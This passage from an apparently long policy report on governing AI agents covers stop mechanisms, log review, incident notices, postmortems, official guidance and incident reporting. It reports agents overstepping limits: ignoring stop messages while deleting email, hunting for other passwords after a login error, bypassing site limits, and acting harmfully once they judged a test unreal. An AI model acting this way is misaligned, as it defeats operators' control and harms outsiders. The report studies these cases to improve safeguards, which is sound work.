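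The operator also needs a way to stop the agent that works without the agent's cooperation. Summer Yue's messages did not stop the agent from deleting her email, and she had to run to the computer. An operator can test a stop in a few minutes by starting a long, harmless task, stopping it from a phone, and checking that background programs have ended too. The operator should also practise revoking the agent's passwords, which works even if a copy of the agent is still running somewhere. The evidence again comes from incidents, but an operator hardly needs more evidence to justify such a quick test.

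### Logs, notices and postmortems

Operators can find failures sooner by reading their agents' logs. Only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues recorded or audited their agents' actions. Operators can't rely on an agent's closing message instead, because in 68 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong. Even a late review can still help. Anthropic found suspicious runs on the first day of its July review, which uncovered incidents going back to April but missed one from January.

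Nobody can read everything an agent produces, so an operator with little time could start with the irreversible actions, messages to outsiders, and requests that a server refused. A refusal may mean that the agent was trying to exceed its permissions. In the example above, with eight irreversible actions a day, this review might take 15 minutes.

When an agent has harmed someone, the operator should tell them promptly. A company can then change stolen passwords, and a police department can drop a false tip before a detective spends time on it. Giving notice is somewhat embarrassing for the operator and may expose it to a legal claim. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four incidents, but the Philadelphia police still objected to how long the company took to detect and report the false tip. The case for prompt notice is mainly moral, and it would hold even if notices did nothing to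 prevent future accidents. Operators can decide in advance who will send notices, so that an internal argument doesn't delay them for days.

A postmortem, which records what happened and what the operator changed afterwards, can prevent a failure from happening again. Writing one may take several days, and it should rely on logs, not on the agent's explanation. The first version may be wrong, so the operator should be ready to publish a correction. In its first version, Anthropic wrongly accepted its models' stated belief that their targets were simulated.

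The evidence that postmortems work is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of incidents were no more careful about approvals than those who hadn't, so publishing a warning may do little by itself. Anthropic used its internal incident log more effectively. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other passwords, and auto mode is now meant to block that behavior. A postmortem should therefore end with a change to the software or to permissions, because such a change protects even people who never read the postmortem.

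### Whether strict limits defeat the purpose of an experiment

Operators such as Sage run agents in the real world to find out what they do without guidance. One objection to safeguards is that if a person approves every email and a sandbox blocks every unexpected action, operators learn only how agents behave under supervision, and the agents may even look safer than they are.

The objection is right about some limits, since an operator who tells the agent exactly what to do learns little about its judgement. But an operator can let the agent choose freely and hold back only the effect. An email waiting for approval shows whom the agent picked and what it wrote, and a blocked deletion shows that the agent would have deleted the data. The agents using YoloFS could make any change to the files, and the experiment recorded their mistakes without losing the originals.

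Blocking an agent's emails does lose some information, because the researcher cannot see how the agent would have handled an angry reply. Volunteers can provide some of it, as Anthropic's employees did when they haggled with Claudius. Volunteers behave differently from strangers, but they have agreed to take part.

A more serious difficulty is that agents may behave differently when they recognise a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, the newest models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was not real. A sealed test can therefore overstate the danger, and could understate it if a model behaves well because it recognises the test. Anthropic accepted some loss of realism in October when it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

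A few experiments can only be run on the live internet. A reasonable minimum for these is Anthropic's condition for outside testers, that they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. The operator can start with a small group of people who have agreed to take part, read the logs, and widen the agent's access if nothing serious has gone wrong. Some results will arrive months later, but the delay affects the operator, who chose to run the experiment, whereas releasing an agent too early can harm people who never agreed to take part.

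## How private rules could become shared standards

Anthropic could impose rules on its outside testers because they wanted access to its unreleased models. It has no such leverage over Railway, Sage or a person running OpenClaw at home. A rule reaches operators like these only if a body with wider influence adopts it, and outsiders can rely on it only if they can check who follows it. By December 2026 governments and industry groups had published plenty of advice on agents, but none of the main documents was binding.

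### Official guidance in December 2026

NIST, the US standards agency, announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February. Under the initiative, NIST writes voluntary guidelines to support standards that industry will set, encourages open protocols through which agents can work together, and researches agents' security and identity. Comments on its first papers were due in March and April. In October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on how systems can recognise an agent and decide what it may do. NIST is still settling some of the terminology that it intends to inform later standards. On 9 November it released draft terms for attacks on agents and defences against them (NIST, 2026), with comments open until 18 December.

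NIST's most practical document so far, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), deals with failures like those in Anthropic's tests. It was written with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and came out in mid-October. It calls agents "SI agents", for "super intelligence", the federal government's name for AI since a September executive order. Its ten voluntary practices range from limiting an agent's access to notifying the government after an incident. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit organisations that deploy them.

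The most cautious advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance that six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published on 1 May (CISA, 2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. A person should approve actions such as deleting critical records, and the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Many operators probably allow agents to do more than this, judging by the August survey on production changes that Plumb reported.

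Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It covers advance limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls and user responsibilities. The current version, 1.5, dated 20 May, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It distinguishes limits in software from limits in the prompt, and applies the framework to OpenClaw as an example. It also recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. This is an easy way to detect approval fatigue, since someone who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them.

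Last December, OWASP, a software security nonprofit, released a list of the ten main security risks of agents, crediting more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The list can help an operator decide what to examine, but it is not a certificate.

Much of this advice comes from security specialists and concentrates on attackers, who played no apparent part in the ten incidents compared earlier. OWASP's list and NIST's draft terminology are about security, and most of the invented scenarios in the joint guidance involve a malicious person. The October practices, by contrast, exclude actions that an attacker caused. Many precautions work in both cases. A restricted password, for example, limits the damage whether the agent made a mistake or followed a planted instruction. But advice about attackers would not have helped Sage deal with agents that thanked people too readily.

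Operators can ignore all of this guidance, but they are still responsible for the harm their agents do. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents even though the framework is voluntary. A court might also consider published guidance when deciding whether an operator was careful enough, which would give that guidance some force after an accident.

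### From postmortem to audited requirement

A rule can pass through five stages before it becomes a standard. First, an operator publishes a postmortem after an incident. Second, it adopts a rule for its own agents. Third, it requires its partners to follow the same rule. Fourth, a government or industry body includes the rule in common guidance. Fifth, a law, contract or certification scheme requires it, and an independent party checks that operators comply. Rules can skip stages or stop at any of them.

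The rule that an agent's instructions should state what it may and may not do gained support quickly. Anthropic published its postmortem on 30 July 2026 and made the rule a condition for outside testers a month later. By mid-October, NIST, NSA and CISA were recommending much the same thing. The agencies may have reached the idea independently, since OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had had similar incidents.

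| Practice | Private rule | Applied to others | Common guidance | Audited requirement for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the permitted scope in the prompt | Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic's outside testers | NIST, NSA and CISA | None known |
| Give an agent only the access its task needs | Replit's separate databases, July 2025 | Default for Replit's users | ASD's ACSC; IMDA; NIST, NSA and CISA | None known |
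| Have a person approve irreversible actions | Tarcza's team at Amazon | None known | ASD's ACSC; IMDA | None known |
| Have a person approve first contact with strangers | Sage, April 2026 | None known | No specific rule | None known |

The practice that mainly protects outsiders has spread least. Companies have their own reasons to protect their databases, but the people who receive unwanted emails aren't on the committees that write guidance. The joint guidance lists "network egress", meaning data leaving an organisation's network, among the actions that may need approval. Sending an email is a kind of egress, but the usual concern with egress is leaked data rather than the time strangers lose to unwanted email.

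Common guidance is also usually too general to audit. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting an agent's access to "what is necessary to perform intended tasks", and PocketOS could have argued in good faith that its token was necessary for managing web domains. An auditor needs a more exact rule, such as one that no password or token an agent in the test environment can reach may work in production. The auditor could search every file the agent can read and try each credential on a harmless production request, such as listing the storage volumes. If the server accepts one, the company fails. PocketOS would have failed this check before its agent deleted anything, whichever model the agent used.

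### What developers disclose

Operators choosing an agent, and anyone who might audit it, depend partly on what its developer publishes. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They searched public documents for 45 pieces of information on each agent, eight of them about safety, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Developers made substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

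Of the 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information. Agents that businesses configure for their own use had the largest gaps, with 66 percent of entries empty, compared with 44 percent for chat-based agents. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information on outside testing. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself and not just its underlying model. This matters because most of what went wrong at PocketOS was outside the model.

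These figures measure only what developers have published about safety. A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, and the researchers did not test the agents' safeguards themselves. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, yet in 2026 its developer was running tests without knowing that they were connected to the internet. The figures are also almost a year old, and some developers have probably published more since.

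For 21 agents, the Index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six were set up to look like ordinary Chrome users to the websites they visited. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, so a website can verify where the request came from. An identity standard could make such signatures normal, but they would show a website only which agent sent the request. Scott Shambaugh needed to know who was running the agent that attacked him, which would require a standard that links an agent's identity to an operator who can be contacted.

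Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. The empty entries support the first conclusion well. Requirements might not make agents safer, though, because a company can fill in eight boxes without changing anything else.

### How incidents become known

Basing a standard on evidence also requires knowing what goes wrong, and each existing source of incident reports has a weakness. Editors at the AI Incident Database review public submissions and can make an entry more cautious than the news coverage, as they did with the incident involving Summer Yue's inbox. But most entries start from news coverage, so a little-publicized failure like the $2,400 cloud bill is unlikely to appear. The OECD's monitor processes news automatically and can cover far more stories, but it also repeats disputed claims, as it did with Amazon's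 outages.

Company disclosures can draw on logs that no journalist has seen. Nobody outside Anthropic, for example, could have established that one of its agents tried eight times to quit. But the company decides whether to publish, when, and how much. Amazon has disclosed far less about its December outage than Anthropic has about its tests, so a database built from disclosures would make Anthropic look more accident-prone than Amazon, whether or not it is.

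In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies promise a fourth source, shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. The Call sets no deadlines, though speed is the main advantage an alert could have over a published report. Anthropic's July report came out too late to warn the UK's AI Security Institute, and an alert that took a week would also have been too late.

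RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments consider requiring incident reports. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. That deadline would have brought Anthropic's first notice forward by a few days, but it would have applied only after the break-ins were discovered, which took three to seven months. A reporting deadline therefore does little unless companies must also look for incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Both are useful, because a report to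 a regulator warns other companies only if someone passes the information on.

Any reporting system needs to define an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA count cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The deletion at PocketOS fits this definition. The AI Village thank-you emails probably don't, because Sage had given the agents email accounts and a goal that invited them to contact strangers. Under this definition, an operator who sets few limits could have little to report. Counting harm to people who never agreed to take part, whatever the operator had allowed, would close that gap.

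The same document also defines near-misses, where an incident was a foreseeable risk but did not happen. This definition would cover the faulty sandboxes that Anthropic found in its other tests, where no outside system was harmed. There is still no common scale of severity. The agencies advise each organisation to create its own and leave a shared one to future work. Until there is one, two signatories of the Paris Call can disagree in good faith on whether the same event is serious enough for an alert.

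### The White House accord and small operators

The nearest thing to an audited requirement comes from the White House. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its work within limits, are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement a voluntary accord the companies signed in September.

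Even strict standards would leave out most of the operators in this report. Only three of the ten incidents compared earlier involved agents run by one of the six companies, and Anthropic ran the agents in all three. Sage, Replit, PocketOS, Railway, Amazon and the private individuals who run OpenClaw are not among the six. The accord might still reach small operators indirectly, for example if the standards lead OpenAI or Anthropic to ship their agents with safer settings, but no control at Anthropic would have changed the permissions of a Railway token.

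Applying the same audits to everyone would not solve this. OpenAI could easily afford a hypothetical $20,000 annual audit. For a company the size of PocketOS, that audit would cost more than 60 times as much as the $300 second backup in the earlier example, and the backup would probably do more good. Requirements on the companies that supply small operators look more promising, because a safe default like Replit's separate databases protects every customer at once. A standard could require hosting companies to issue tokens restricted to one kind of operation and to delay deletions however they are requested.

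### Steam boilers and aviation reports

Engineers faced a similar problem with high-pressure steam engines. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex systems, describes in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994) how the engines spread before anyone properly understood why their boilers burst. Hundreds of explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,000 people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Congress required inspections in 1838, but John Burke's history *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) explains that the law gave inspectors no criteria, and the explosions continued. A law of 1852 added pressure tests and licences for engineers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its general boiler code only in 1915.

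The failure of the 1838 law is a warning for the White House accord, under which the auditors are due a month before the standards. The gap is harmless if the standards are specific. But if they only tell companies to have "appropriate" controls, the auditors will have no specific requirements to check, like the inspectors of 1838.

The comparison with boilers fails in two ways. First, a boiler changes only through wear between inspections, whereas an operator can replace an agent's model overnight, and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own instructions. A standard for agents would therefore need to specify which changes require a new check. Second, boiler makers had to wait for research into metal and steam, but operators already know how to restrict a password or store a backup elsewhere, so the slow progress on boilers doesn't justify taking decades over agents.

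Aviation offers a precedent for learning from mistakes before they kill anyone. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not get the warning. About six weeks later a TWA flight made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. NASA describes both flights in *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, its account of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it has run since 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The regulator, the FAA, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

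AI companies could use a neutral body like this, but they would have less reason to report to it. Protection from penalties encourages pilots to report because the FAA can suspend their licences, but most people who run agents have no licence to lose. Removing names would also hide the source less well. There are thousands of pilots, but only a few organisations could have filed a report about an unreleased model that spent 30 hours attacking the wrong company. AI incidents can also go unnoticed for longer. A pilot who nearly hits a ridge usually finds out, but Anthropic's staff did not know for months that they had anything to report.

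### The case for setting standards early

The strongest reason to act soon is that operators keep repeating each other's mistakes. PocketOS relied on written rules nine months after such rules had failed at Replit. Information alone did not prevent the repeat, and outsiders like the renters at the counter could not check PocketOS's precautions. A requirement would also help careful companies, which otherwise restrict tokens and rehearse backups at their own expense while competitors skip both.

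The main risk is that a standard makes a poor practice compulsory. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends that several agents approve actions of moderate importance, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. But agents running on the same model did not reliably catch each other's mistakes in Project Vend or in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues. Agents built on different models might do better, but the recommendation should not become law in its current form. Requiring people to approve every action would also be a mistake, because of approval fatigue. The six agencies behind the guidance describe the relevant standards as immature.

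Some private rules could become shared standards before everything is settled, provided they are chosen carefully. Restricted credentials, separately stored backups and a way to stop the agent without its cooperation depend little on how any particular model behaves, so they are unlikely to become outdated when the next one appears. Rules about monitors, approval steps and teams of agents are less certain, and could remain guidance for now or come with an expiry date. Amazon, for example, set its extra reviews to last 90 days, which gave it a natural point to check whether they had worked.

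Standards could also punish the wrong companies. Claude Code had the most complete safety disclosure of any agent in the Index, but it was also one of eight with known security incidents or reported concerns. A customer or regulator who ranked agents by known incidents would favour developers who publish nothing, and other companies would soon learn to do the same. Regulators could reduce this problem by penalising concealment and late notice more heavily than the incident itself, while still letting people who were harmed claim compensation. A company would have little reason to report quickly if it faced the same penalty for telling the Philadelphia police about a false tip after one day as after 81.
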